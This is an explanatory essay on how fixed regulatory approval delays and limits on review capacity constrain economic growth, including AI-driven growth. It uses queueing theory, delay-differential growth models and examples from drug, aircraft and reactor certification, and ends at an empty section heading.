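# Fixed approval delays and approval capacity limits as constraints on growth

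## What is the difference between an approval delay and a limit on approval capacity?

Pre-market approval means that a company may not sell or operate a product until a public authority has examined evidence about it and given permission. In the United States, new medicines, aircraft designs and nuclear reactors all need it. Approval can hold back an economy in two ways. It may take a fixed time for each product, so that everything reaches the market later. Or the authority may only be able to process a certain number of cases a year, however many arrive. Suppose that artificial intelligence (AI) made it possible to design ten times as many new products. Under a fixed delay, ten times as many would reach the market, a few years late. If the authority were already working at its limit, about as many would reach the market as before. The two are easy to confuse because the company that has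 applied has to wait in both cases.

### What regulators approve

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as the combination of two powers. The regulator makes a firm test its product, then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may go ahead. Much regulation has only one of these powers. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mostly inspects food without approving it before sale (Carpenter, 2024, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*).

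A drug's "sponsor", the firm applying for approval, tests the drug on animals and then on people, and sends the regulator the results and manufacturing data in a very large dossier. For a reactor design, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects a close analysis of how the plant would respond to accidents and natural events, and its rules also require an assessment of the effects of a large commercial aircraft hitting it. Hiring more reviewers does not shorten a clinical trial, and Carpenter and Ezell argue that most of the cost of regulating medicines comes from the required tests rather than the agency's decision.

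Certifying an aircraft involves a longer exchange between the manufacturer and the regulator. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases. The manufacturer presents the aircraft and applies for certification, and the agency decides which rules the design must meet. The manufacturer then proposes how it will show that the design meets each rule, by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. It builds and flies prototypes while the agency inspects them and oversees the flight tests. At the end, the agency approves the design by issuing a type certificate.

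A production certificate covers the factory, and its holder can get an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft it builds to an approved design without proving anything further about that design. A manufacturer that has only a type certificate, which covers the design, must present each aircraft to the FAA for inspection. This arrangement normally lasts no more than six months, and the FAA warns on its *Production Certificates* page of delays in those inspections "due to limited FAA resources".

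Reactors fall somewhere in between. The NRC certifies a design for 15 years, independently of any site, and US federal regulations (eCFR) define a standard design as one that can serve several units or sites "without reopening or repeating the review". The builder still needs permission for each site. One route is a combined licence. *Design Certification of Large Light Water Reactors in the U.S* (Bradford, 2018) explains that this licence authorises construction and, with conditions, operation at one site for 40 years. Few designs are certified. The list in the NRC's *Design Certification Applications for New Reactors*, last updated in February 2025, had eight entries, one of them an amendment to an earlier design.

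A regulator's workload therefore depends on what it approves. If it approves designs, building a thousand copies of one airliner adds no design reviews, and the workload rises only with the number of new designs. The workload rises with output if the regulator must review each copy or each site. An AI-driven boom in building existing designs would create a very different workload for the same agency than an AI-driven boom in inventing new ones.

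### Where the time goes

The time between a finished design and its first sale has four parts: testing, active review, waiting for the applicant to answer the regulator's questions, and waiting in a queue until a reviewer is free. The approval delay, written τ (tau), runs from filing to permission. It includes most of the testing for aircraft, because manufacturers fly certification tests after applying, but little of the testing for drugs, because sponsors finish their main trials before filing for marketing approval. Comparisons of "approval times" across industries can be badly wrong if they ignore this difference.

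The European Medicines Agency (EMA) counts its own time separately from the applicant's. Its scientific committees have at most 210 days to assess a new medicine, or 150 under an accelerated procedure. When they send the company questions, the clock stops until the company answers. The EMA's *Annual activity report 2025* reports that these clock stops averaged 159 days in 2025, and the agency's *Key achievements in 2025* reports that this was 46 days below the 2022 peak. Citeline's *EMA Tightens Clock-Stop Rules To Address Impact On Drug Approval Timelines* reports that the average clock stop in 2022 lasted longer than the average assessment.

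Shortening a clock stop brings a medicine to patients sooner, but it does not by itself let the agency assess more medicines in a year, because only active review takes much of the reviewers' time.

### Delay and capacity as separate quantities

Review capacity, μ (mu), is the greatest number of applications a regulator can decide in a year. The application rate, λ (lambda), is the number filed in a year. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has long modeled the two kinds of waiting separately. *Queueing Network Model Inputs and Outputs*, a textbook chapter on computer performance, distinguishes a "delay center", where every customer has its own server, from a "queueing center", where customers compete for the same server. A one-year endurance test that each manufacturer runs on its own rig is a delay center, because it takes a year no matter how many manufacturers are testing.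 A team of five specialists who must read every test report is a queueing center.

Delay and capacity can change independently. Suppose a regulator has 200 reviewers and each application takes two reviewer-years of work. The regulator can then decide 100 applications a year, whether it spreads the work on each one over one calendar year or three. If reviews take three years because of tests and correspondence, doubling the staff raises capacity (μ) to 200 applications a year but leaves the delay (τ) at three years. Abolishing a compulsory waiting period reduces τ without changing μ. Some reforms affect both. Dropping half of the required analyses, for example, would probably reduce both calendar time and reviewers' hours.

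What ties these quantities to the pile of open cases is Little's law:

number under review = application rate × average time in the system

The operations researcher John Little published a proof of Little's law in 1961, and *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little 2011) gives a very short version. If A is the area under a graph of the number of open applications over T years, starting and ending at zero, the average number open is A/T. A is also the total time that the N applications spent in the system, because an application in the system counts towards the number open and accumulates waiting time at the same moment. The average time per application is therefore A/N. Applications arrived at a rate of N/T a year, and multiplying this by A/N gives A/T, the average number open.

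The law holds regardless of the order in which the regulator takes cases, and even if applications arrive unevenly. It also holds if some cases are still open at the start or end of the period, but the average time then includes only time spent within the period. If the backlog is growing, this average understates how long the newest applicants will wait.

With a three-year review and 100 filings a year, the regulator has 300 cases open. If filings rise to 1,000 a year, it has 3,000 open, and each still takes three years if there are enough staff to handle them. At two reviewer-years per case, that requires 2,000 reviewers instead of 200. If the regulator keeps only 200 reviewers and still decides 100 cases a year, the backlog grows by 900 applications every year.

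### Why waits lengthen before the limit

Queues form even when average filings are below capacity, unless applications arrive at even intervals and every review takes the same time. Reviewers who are idle in a quiet month cannot work ahead on applications that nobody has filed yet, so they fall behind when a busy month follows. The closer the regulator runs to its limit, the less spare capacity it has to catch up.

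The simplest random queue goes by the name M/M/1. The average time in the system, waiting and review together, is 1/(μ − λ), a result that the lecture notes *The M/M/1 system* derive with the help of Little's law. For a capacity of 100 decisions a year:

| Applications a year (λ) | Average time in the system | Average number of open cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 years (about 7 days) | 1 |
| 90 | 0.1 years (about 37 days) | 9 |
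| 99 | 1 year | 99 |

The review itself takes under four days on average in all three rows. But increasing filings by 10%, from 90 to 99, makes the average total time ten times as long.

The formula relies on the strong assumptions that applications arrive independently of one another at a constant average rate and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. It also assumes that a single reviewer takes cases in order of arrival, that λ stays below μ, and that the system has run long enough to reach a steady state.

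The assumption of a single reviewer affects the numbers most, and no drug or aircraft regulator has only one. With many teams working in parallel, and the same randomness otherwise, the average wait for a free team is 1/(μ − λ) multiplied by the chance that a new application finds every team busy. Suppose there are 300 teams that each take three years per case on average, which again makes a capacity of 100 a year. At 90 filings a year, that chance is roughly one in twenty, and the average wait is about two days on top of the three years of review. At 99 filings, the chance is about 80 percent and the wait is nearly ten months. A large agency can therefore run much closer to its limit before the wait becomes noticeable, but the wait then grows more suddenly.

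The assumption that the queue has settled to its long-run average is also doubtful. If an agency receives 99 filings a year and can decide 100, a queue that starts empty takes decades to reach that average, because it grows only when filings happen to cluster or reviews happen to run slow. The exact figures near the limit are therefore a poor forecast for any real agency, though they are reliable in showing that the queue gets longer as filings approach capacity. If filings keep growing every year, the queue never settles.

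### Growth rates and levels

Whether either kind of waiting matters for an economy depends on how fast the economy is growing. A quantity that grows exponentially at a continuous yearly rate g is multiplied by e^(gt) after t years and doubles every 0.693/g years, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. The doubling time is about 23 years at 3 percent a year and 2.3 years at 30 percent, so a three-year review takes a small part of the doubling time at the lower rate and more than all of it at the higher rate. Small differences in the rate also compound. In the lecture notes *Economic Growth*, an income of 100 becomes about 1,922 after a century at 3 percent and about 220,000 at 8 percent.

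A *level effect* raises or lowers output once without changing the later growth rate, while a *growth effect* changes the rate itself. In *On the mechanics of economic development*, the economist Lucas called this distinction fundamental in thinking about policy and complained that even sophisticated discussions blur it. His main example is saving. In the standard growth model of his time, a society that saves more ends up richer than one that saves less, but doesn't grow faster in the long run. A level effect can look like a growth effect while it is happening. If a country removes an inefficiency that had reduced output by 5 percent, and the gain arrives over ten years, growth is about half a percentage point higher for that decade and then falls back.

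That model takes the pace of technical change as given, which makes it hard for any policy to have a growth effect, and Lucas himself thought the evidence on trade policy posed a paradox for it. Whether a constraint has a growth effect depends on the model. A fixed approval delay may or may not have one, depending on whether it sits inside a growth loop, a cycle in which output is used to make more of the equipment that produced it. A fixed approval capacity limits the number of new approvals each year, and how much this slows growth depends on how far growth relies on newly approved designs.

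### What an average approval time leaves out

Suppose two regulators each receive 100 applications a year, decide 100, and take three years on average. By Little's law, both have 300 cases open. At the first, tests and correspondence fill all three years, and the staff could decide 500 cases a year. At the second, the review takes one year, but the staff can decide only 100 cases a year, so applications spend the other two years in a queue left over from an earlier surge. If filings double, the first regulator decides 200 cases a year, still taking three years for each. The second still decides 100, and its backlog grows by 100 a year. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the average approval time or the yearly totals of filings, decisions and open cases, because they were the same for both regulators.

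A count of open cases at each stage would distinguish a fixed delay from a capacity limit. Little's law applies to each stage separately, so if 200 applications are waiting for a reviewer and reviewers take up 100 a year, the average wait is two years. Staff numbers and hours worked per case would give a direct estimate of capacity, μ. The number of decisions gives only a lower bound, because an agency with spare capacity decides only as many cases as it receives. In 2025 the EMA recommended 104 new human medicines and gave negative opinions on 7, so it had capacity for at least 111 such opinions that year. The recent fall in its approval times does not settle anything about capacity either, because the EMA attributes most of that fall to shorter clock stops.

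The most informative records cover a large rise in filings. If decisions kept pace and approval times stayed flat with the same staff, the regulator had spare capacity. If the number of decisions stayed flat while open cases piled up, capacity was the constraint. If decisions and staff both doubled, the regulator may well have been at its limit and raised that limit by hiring.

Even then, measuring from the filing date can miss part of the queue. Bradford describes a pre-application stage in the NRC's process for certifying a reactor design, and a manufacturer briefs the FAA on a new aircraft at the start of a project. A regulator short of staff could keep firms waiting before they file, and firms that expect a long wait may file late or not at all. Detecting this would require the date of first contact as well as the filing date.

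## When does a fixed delay only postpone growth, and when does it slow it?

If a regulator has unlimited review capacity, applications never queue, and only the approval delay (τ) holds products back. If those products go to consumers, the economy follows the same path τ years later. But if they are machines that make more machines, every round of reinvestment has to wait, so growth is slower for as long as the delay applies.

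### A delay outside the growth loop

Suppose that companies design new medicines and holiday airliners, that the value of these products grows at a steady rate g, and that nobody uses them to build factories. If approval takes τ years, the products on sale today are the ones that would otherwise have been on sale τ years ago:

delayed output at time t = undelayed output at time t − τ

If output grows exponentially at rate g, a fixed delay of τ makes it e^(−gτ) times what it would have been. The growth rate does not change, because the delay shifts the whole curve later by τ without changing its shape.

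How much a fixed delay lowers output depends on how fast the economy is growing. At 3 percent a year, a three-year delay multiplies output by e^(−0.09), lowering it by about 9 percent. At 0.7 a year, or doubling about once a year, the same delay lowers output by a factor of e^2.1, or about 8. People in both economies get everything three years late, so the loss is the same for someone who only cares about when a product arrives, but larger in the faster economy for someone who cares about relative size. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production, which would matter a great deal between military rivals.

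Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, also argues that slow adoption of AI "delays the explosion rather than stopping it". This is right if the delay happens once, before the loop starts. He gets a similar result for start-up money in the second part of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). Investors divert a share of GDP into a fully automated sector, which then reinvests everything it makes. The share they divert shifts the growth path up or down but doesn't change the long-run growth rate. With 13 percent of GDP, the economy's output first doubles after about five years, and with 0.1 percent, after about twelve. Cutting the seed investment by a factor of 130 therefore causes a one-time delay of about seven years.

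A fixed delay can postpone growth without slowing it even when growth is not steady. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, models poorer economies that trail the leading ones by a fixed number of years while growth speeds up everywhere. An economy ten years behind the leader is about 26 percent poorer if both grow at 3 percent a year. If both grow at a continuous rate of 30 percent a year, the same ten-year lag makes it about 20 times poorer.

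Abolishing an approval delay of this kind would immediately release everything under review. Output would jump by a factor of e^(gτ), then grow at the same rate as before.

### A delay inside the loop

Now suppose that the product is a robot, a power plant or a machine tool, and that the economy uses it to make more of the same. Let K be the stock of working equipment. If new equipment starts work as soon as it exists, the stock adds aK a year and grows at the no-delay growth rate, a. With a delay, the equipment that starts work today is what the loop made τ years ago, when its stock was smaller:

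dK/dt = a × K(t − τ)

If the stock grows at a steady rate g, then τ years ago it was e^(−gτ) times its present size. Putting this into the equation and dividing by K gives

g = a × e^(−gτ)

The growth rate appears on both sides of the equation because the delay slows growth more when growth is faster. A fast-growing economy was much smaller three years ago, so the batch of equipment it paid for then is small relative to the economy today.

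To solve for g, multiply both sides by τe^(gτ):

gτ × e^(gτ) = aτ

Mathematicians have a name for the function that undoes this kind of expression. The Lambert W function, W(y), is the number that gives y when multiplied by its own exponential. For example, W(2.718) is 1, because 1 × e^1 is 2.718. Here gτ is the number and aτ is the result, so gτ = W(aτ), and

g = W(aτ)/τ

For small y, W(y) is close to y, and the growth rate is close to a. For large y, W(y) grows roughly like the logarithm of y.

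Binder expects a fully automated economy to double about once a year, so a = 0.7 is a natural example:

| Delay (τ) | Growth rate (g) | Doubling time | Size of the loop when it made the equipment that starts work today (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 1.0 years | 1 |
| 1 year | 0.45 | 1.5 years | 0.64 |
| 3 years | 0.29 | 2.4 years | 0.42 |
| 5 years | 0.23 | 3.1 years | 0.32 |
| 10 years | 0.15 | 4.5 years | 0.22 |

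Growth of 30 percent a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth, is a continuous rate of about 0.26. A delay of about 3.7 years throughout the loop would slow this economy to that rate. These figures treat a as constant and ignore that old equipment keeps wearing out while new equipment waits. If a is 0.7 because the loop makes 0.8 and loses 0.1 to wear, a three-year delay lowers growth to 0.26 rather than 0.29.

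With a fixed delay, better technology raises the growth rate less than proportionally. Doubling a to 1.4 with a three-year delay raises g only from about 0.29 to 0.41. Leaving a unchanged and halving the delay to a year and a half raises g nearly as much, to 0.39. With the three-year delay, multiplying a by ten, to 7, gives a g of 0.75, and multiplying it by a hundred gives 1.3. The growth rate has no absolute ceiling, since W keeps rising as its argument does, but beyond some point each tenfold improvement in the machines adds a roughly similar amount to the growth rate, whereas without the delay it would multiply the growth rate by ten.

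The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes an extreme case, a minimal solar power system that is designed to last only one year and whose output is used to build more such systems. One version, with storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission, could grow at up to about 20 a year before accounting for supply-chain lags, doubling every 13 days. If each new set of panels and factories then waited three years for permission to operate, the equation gives growth of 1.0 a year, or a doubling time of eight months. That is still very fast, but the delay has slowed growth by a factor of 20.

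The equation applies only if the loop drives growth, and in today's economy it mostly doesn't. More factories need more workers, which the loop can't produce, so returns to extra equipment diminish. In the standard growth model that Lucas discussed, a permanent delay in putting equipment to work therefore has only a level effect. If equipment earns a third of income and the economy grows at 3 percent, a three-year delay lowers output by about 4 percent but doesn't change long-run growth. The delay does slow long-run growth when robots and AI replace the workers, because the loop can then make everything it needs.

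### Can the wait overlap with growth?

The equation also assumes that finished equipment stands idle until the regulator decides. That is reasonable for a factory that must pass a review after construction, but a poor fit for a plant that needs a licence before construction, such as a US reactor under a combined licence. A company that expects to build a plant in three years could file now, before it has the money or the steel, and keep growing in the meantime. No output would wait for permission, and with unlimited review capacity the loop could in principle keep growing at rate a.

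Filing early takes a lot of foresight. In a loop that grows at 0.7 a year, companies would have to file today for about eight times as many plants as they are now starting, and know what they wanted to build and where. If an application needs operating data from the previous plant, they cannot file early at all. A type certificate helps in another way, because later copies of an approved aircraft skip the design review.

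Investors can make each round of growth wait for the previous one, even if the regulator doesn't. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes this for AI computing power. Investors would rather expand about tenfold at a time, checking the returns from each step before paying for the next, than pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. Each step then takes at least as long as a project's lead time, so longer lead times slow the expansion. A power company's lenders could well do the same and refuse to finance the next hundred plants until the first ten had permission to run.

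Whether an approval delay belongs in the equation depends on whether the next round of investment can start before the previous approval comes through. If it can, the delay is a matter of planning and comes closer to postponing growth than to slowing it. The figures in the table apply when it can't.

### Delays that end gradually

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, considered delays in investment and concluded that they could safely ignore them. Their model has a softer kind of delay than the one above. Investment spending takes effect gradually, as a moving average of past spending in which recent spending counts most. If s is the share of output saved and A is the yearly output per dollar of equipment, the no-delay growth rate is As, which is a in the notation here. A parameter η (eta) sets how quickly spending takes effect, and the average lag is 1/η.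 The growth rate is

g = η × (−1 + √(1 + 4a/η)) / 2

When η equals a, the growth rate is 0.618 times the no-delay rate. For a = 0.7, the average lag in that case is about 17 months.

With a gradual lag averaging three years and a = 0.7, the formula gives growth of about 0.34, compared with 0.29 for a sharp three-year delay. Under the gradual lag, 28 percent of spending becomes productive within a year, and about 5 percent takes more than nine years. The output of the early equipment is reinvested straight away, and in a growing economy this adds more to growth than the late equipment takes away. Growth g satisfies g × (1 + gτ) = a under the gradual lag, where τ is the average lag, and g × e^(gτ) = a under the sharp delay. Because e^(gτ) is always larger than 1 + gτ when growth is positive, the sharp delay always gives lower growth for the same a and τ.

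The two models differ more as the technology improves. With a three-year average lag, doubling a to 1.4 raises growth to 0.54 in the gradual model and 0.41 in the sharp one. With a = 7, growth is 1.37 and 0.75, respectively. For large a, growth in the gradual model rises with the square root of a rather than logarithmically, because some of every dollar spent becomes productive immediately.

Approval is closer to a sharp delay, because a company normally cannot run part of a power plant while it waits for permission. Real approval times vary between cases, so an actual regulator would fall somewhere between the two models.

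Erdil and Besiroglu reached their relaxed conclusion because they thought the average lag would likely be a few years, which would reduce growth by a constant factor, and they were much less sure about A and s than about that factor. They seem right about the relative uncertainty. But they were asking whether growth would pass 30 percent a year, and a constant factor can matter a lot to the answer. An economy with a no-delay rate of 0.3 is just over that threshold, and a gradual lag averaging three years lowers its rate to 0.19, well below it.

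### A whole economy with lags

In a real economy, some kinds of equipment take much longer to put to work than others. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models 398 industries using US government tables of what each one buys from the others. Binder assumes full automation but no other technical progress, and calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if they reinvested everything. With factories staffed around the clock, and after paying for robots and computing, that rate is 0.79 a year before any lags are included.

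He then adds lags by raising the amount of capital that each industry needs. Suppose a machine enters service τ years after it was made. In an economy growing at rate g, the resources used to make it could have multiplied by e^(gτ) in the meantime, so he multiplies the capital requirement by roughly that factor. (Binder subtracts the normal interest rate from g, because measured capital costs already include it.) Since this adjustment both depends on the growth rate and affects it, he solves for a growth rate that is consistent with the adjustment. With a single kind of equipment, this is the equation g = a × e^(−gτ) again.

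His results, with separate lags for buildings and other structures and for equipment, include these growth rates:

| Equipment lag | No structure lag | Half a year | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Half a year | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

The simple equation does surprisingly well against this. For a half-year lag on everything it gives 0.59, and the 398-industry model gives 0.58.

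The lags in the table cover transport, installation and construction, but not time spent with regulators. Binder counts only half the construction time as the effective lag, because companies buy the materials for a factory gradually as they build it. An approval that starts after the factory is complete would hold up all of the capital for the full period. By his method, a one-year wait at the end would therefore add as much to the effective lag as two extra years of construction.

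When *The AI Industrial Explosion* combines all the adjustments, higher mining and energy costs bring growth down to 0.70, the no-delay rate in the examples above. Average lags of one month for equipment and six months for structures then reduce it to 0.59. The same lags cut the growth rate by 12 percent if factories keep today's working hours and by 21 percent if every factory runs nonstop. The equation predicts this pattern, since a faster loop loses more growth from the same delay.

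Consumption slows growth more than these short lags do. In an illustrative case where people consume part of the output, growth falls from 0.59 to 0.32. In the later article, Binder gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output, and says that one that reinvests everything would still double in well under two years with construction lags. If we take 20 months as the doubling time without delays, which means growth of about 0.42 a year, a delay of exactly three years on all equipment would lengthen the doubling time to 3.2 years. Growth would then be about 24 percent a year, below the threshold for explosive growth.

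Of course, most equipment needs no approval before use. Binder's method can handle this too, and the result is rather discouraging. Take a loop with a = 0.7 in which only a tenth of the equipment, by value, faces a three-year delay:

| Share of equipment delayed by 3 years | Growth rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| 10 percent | 0.51 |
| 50 percent | 0.36 |
| All | 0.29 |

Delaying a tenth of the equipment slows growth almost half as much as delaying all of it, assuming that industries need the different kinds of equipment in fixed proportions. An economy growing at 0.51 will be about 4.7 times its present size in three years, so it has to make the delayed equipment now for an economy of that size. That equipment therefore takes up a much larger part of output than its share of all equipment suggests.

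Fixed proportions are a pessimistic assumption. If reactors face a three-year wait and solar panels don't, a growing economy will presumably build more solar panels, even if they cost somewhat more. The loss is then the extra cost of the substitute, which might be small. A delay in approving a minor input slows the loop this much only when the input has no good substitute.

### Why a fixed delay rules out infinite output

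So far, the growth rate without a delay has been constant. Many growth models of full automation instead have increasing returns, meaning that doubling every input, including knowledge, more than doubles output. Growth then speeds up as the economy gets larger, and in the equations output becomes infinite at a definite date. Davidson's 2021 Open Philanthropy report on explosive growth lists the objection that nobody can believe this result.

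Erdil and Besiroglu derive the result in a form that is easy to work with. If multiplying all inputs by some number multiplies output by that number to the power d, and the economy reinvests a fixed share of output in all of them, then

dY/dt is proportional to Y^(2 − 1/d)

With d = 1 this is ordinary exponential growth. With d = 2, where doubling the inputs quadruples output, the exponent is 1.5. An economy that started growing at 0.7 a year would then double in about ten months. Each later doubling would take 71 percent as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into 2.9 years.

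In theory, the conditions for output to become infinite are not very demanding. Erdil and Besiroglu also model a version in which new ideas get harder to find, with an estimate from US data of how much harder. Output still becomes infinite if doubling the machines and AI workers, with knowledge unchanged, would raise output by more than about 60 percent. None of these versions includes a delay in the feedback loop.

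Now add a fixed delay, so that growth today depends on output τ years ago:

dY/dt = 0.7 × Y(t − τ)^1.5

Take τ as three years, and suppose output was 1 at all times up to the starting date. For the first three years, the right-hand side depends only on output before the start, so output rises by 0.7 a year and reaches 3.1. For the next three years, it depends only on output during the first three, which never exceeded 3.1. The rate of increase is therefore finite throughout, and output reaches about 9.5. The same reasoning shows that output stays finite over every later three-year interval.

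| Years from start | Output with a 3-year delay | Output without delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.1 | infinite (from year 2.9) |
| 6 | 9.5 | |
| 9 | 38 | |
| 12 | about 230 | |

Output can become infinite in one interval only if it was already infinite in the interval before. Since it starts at 1, it stays finite in every interval. This holds for any delay τ above zero, even a day, and for any degree of increasing returns, as long as a finite input gives a finite output.

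Growth still accelerates without limit. Output roughly triples in each of the first two intervals, quadruples in the third and grows sixfold in the fourth. With the delay, output no longer becomes infinite in finite time, so the objection that Davidson lists no longer applies, but the model still does not predict moderate growth. For anyone worried about the speed of growth, the difference between 2.9 years and 12 matters far more in practice than the difference between a factor of 230 and infinity.

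The argument holds only if the fixed delay applies to the whole loop. The gradual lag in Erdil and Besiroglu's model would not be enough, because part of each investment takes effect at once, and with increasing returns that part can still drive output to infinity in finite time. A faster route around the delay would have the same effect. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes feedback loops through AI software, chip technology and chip production, with time lags that increase in that order. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* gives the loop in which robots make robots a longer lag than the one in which AI improves AI. An approval rule for factories or robots would not delay the software loop. If that loop had strong enough increasing returns on its own, only its own lags, such as the time needed to train and test a new model, would keep its output finite.

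## Does certifying every new design set a minimum doubling time?

An economy built on certified machines can generally double in less than five years even if a new design takes five years to certify. In the previous section, the loop doubled every 2.4 years even though every machine had to wait three years for permission, because each batch could start its wait before earlier batches had finished theirs. And when the regulator approves designs rather than machines, companies can keep building the old model while the new one is under review. Certification sets a minimum doubling time only where output cannot grow without a new design, and elsewhere it limits how fast designs improve.

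### Copying and improving

Suppose the regulator has approved a robot that can build more robots, and the number of robots doubles every year. If an improved model then spends five years in review, companies can multiply the approved model 32-fold in the meantime. The doubling time would stay at one year even if the review never ended.

A long review does delay the improvements that would make robots double faster. Forethought estimates that robots could at first double in number about once a year, given abundant AI to control them. With unchanged technology the growth rate would stay the same, while designs that were twice as easy to make would double it. If robots got cheaper at the pace typical of the whole economy, their number would double about three times before their cost halved. The doubling time would then fall to six months after about three years, and to three months a year and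 a half later. If the regulator approved only one such improvement every five years, growth would still accelerate, but later and in steps. The number of robots would double every year for five years, every six months for the next five, and every three months for the five after that.

Reactors are harder to copy than robots or airliners because the builder needs permission for each site. In September 2026 the NRC gave the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government-owned power company, the first US permit to build a BWRX-300, a 300-megawatt reactor, at Clinch River in Tennessee. Blue Energy, which plans to build the same model in Texas, still had to apply for its own permit and filed the first part of its application that month, according to World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026). Each copy of a reactor therefore has its own approval delay,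 so the delayed-growth equation describes reactors better than airliners.

### The bound when every expansion needs a new design

Now suppose that companies cannot expand by copying. Perhaps every suitable site already has a machine on it, or the current model uses a material that nobody can produce more of, so output rises only when a better model replaces the old one. Let each design generation multiply output by R. If each generation has to wait for the approval of the one before, at most t/τ generations fit into t years, and output grows by a factor of at most R^(t/τ). Output has doubled when this factor equals 2. Taking logarithms gives

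minimum doubling time = τ × ln 2 / ln R

| Growth in output per generation (R) | Minimum doubling time, τ = 5 years | Minimum doubling time, τ = 1.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 13.2 years | 4.0 years |
| 2 | 5 years | 1.5 years |
| 10 | 1.5 years | 5.4 months |
| 100 | 9 months | 2.7 months |

These are averages over many generations, since output jumps at each approval and stays flat in between. The certification lag is the minimum doubling time only if each generation doubles output (R = 2), and there is no particular reason to expect that. With a five-year lag, average growth stays below 30 percent a year, the threshold for explosive growth, only if each generation multiplies output by less than about 3.7.

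The bound also treats R as fixed. If companies can copy the current design while they wait, R gets larger the longer they wait. A loop that would grow at rate a without the delay multiplies output by e^(aτ) in τ years, so ln R is aτ, and the lag cancels out of the formula, leaving ln 2 / a. With a = 0.7 and a five-year lag, R is about 33 and the doubling time is back to one year.

The argument for a minimum doubling time therefore requires something other than the regulator to make copies useless. A shortage of sites or materials could do that for a particular product, but it is much harder to see what would do it for a whole economy at once, at least until growth reaches physical limits. Companies that expect a long review also have a reason to put more changes into each design, which raises R.

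### Waiting for approval or filing in parallel

How fast designs improve depends on whether a company waits for approval of one design before starting the next. Suppose each design is 30 percent better than the last, takes six months to draw up and spends five years in review. A company that waits gets one improvement every 5.5 years, so its designs improve at a continuous rate of ln(1.3)/5.5, or about 4.8 percent a year.

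A company that files a new design every year also waits 5.5 years for its first approval, but then gets one every year. From then on, its approved designs improve by 30 percent a year, a continuous rate of about 26 percent. Eleven years after the start, it has six improved designs approved, and the best is 4.8 times as good as the original. The company that waited for each approval before filing its next design has two, and its best is 1.7 times as good as the original.

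The review still keeps the product the faster company can sell five filings behind its newest application, and therefore 3.7 times worse. Like the delay outside the growth loop, this is a level effect and does not slow growth.

The general rule is that the improvement rate equals ln(1.3) divided by the number of years between designs:

| What the next design waits for | Years between designs | Continuous improvement rate |
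|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and the company files as soon as each design is ready | 0.5 | 52% a year |
| Nothing, and the company files once a year | 1 | 26% a year |
| Approval of the previous design | 5.5 | 4.8% a year |
| Approval, then three years of building and operating | 8.5 | 3.1% a year |

By Little's law, a company that files designs in parallel, one every year, has five under review at any time, while a company that waits for each approval before filing again never has more than one. The calculation assumes that the regulator has enough reviewers to handle five at once. Parallel filing also carries the risk that in the fourth year the regulator rejects a feature that the three later designs share.

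US aviation rules also limit very early filing. According to the text of the regulation on CustomsMobile, an application for a type certificate lasts five years for an airliner and three years for most other aircraft, unless the applicant shows at the start that it needs longer. A company could therefore hardly reserve a place for an aircraft it has barely begun to design.

### When a designer needs experience from the last generation

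Kairos Power, a US reactor developer, has overlapped its designs in practice. It applied to build a small test reactor, Hermes, in September 2021 and received its permit in December 2023, according to the NRC's *Hermes* page. Five months before receiving that permit, it applied to build a second plant with two similar reactors, according to the NRC's *Hermes 2* page. The NRC's staff had published their final safety evaluation of the first reactor a month before the second application, which reduced the risk of applying early.

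The larger overlap was with construction. Kairos broke ground on the first reactor in July 2024 and now expects to finish it in 2028, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulator extends Hermes 1 reactor construction deadline*, but it has already broken ground on the second plant. If it had waited to see the first one run, it could not have applied for the second until about five years later than it did. In the meantime, Kairos learned from building non-nuclear structures. Nuclear Engineering International reports that it tried out new construction techniques and design features on them first, and that the company gave this as one reason the nuclear project was late.

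NuScale, another US reactor developer, looks more like the company that waits, though it may not have been waiting for the certificate itself. World Nuclear News' *Uprated NuScale SMR design gets US approval* reports that the NRC certified NuScale's 50-megawatt module in January 2023, and that NuScale applied for approval of a 77-megawatt version the same month. The second application came about six years after the first and was for 54 percent more power per module, an increase of roughly 7 percent a year. Utility Dive reports that the NRC had approved the first design in 2020, after more than three and a half years of review, so NuScale had known for over two years that the design was acceptable.

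A designer can go ahead without operating experience when the next design changes little, or when the changes are easy to test separately. Going ahead is riskier when the main uncertainty is how the whole machine will behave after years of use. The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017, and one crashed in 2018 and another in 2019 after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down. The certification process had failed to catch the danger. A company filing a new derivative of that aircraft every year would probably have had several in review with the same fault.

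Simulation can replace some of this experience if engineers understand the physics and have measurements to check the model against. It helps less with corrosion in a new alloy or the mistakes of tired maintenance crews, where the problem may be one nobody thought to model. AI may well make simulations better and cheaper, but they still need data from real machines.

Test programmes can supply such data sooner. Four advanced test reactors had reached criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department Continues to Deliver on President Trump's Directive* (2026). In October the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies use results from the Energy and War Departments' demonstration reactors in commercial applications. Companies must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according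 to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Old evidence is therefore most useful for designs that change least. A company that wants a large R will usually need more new evidence and may have to wait for it.

### How long certification takes

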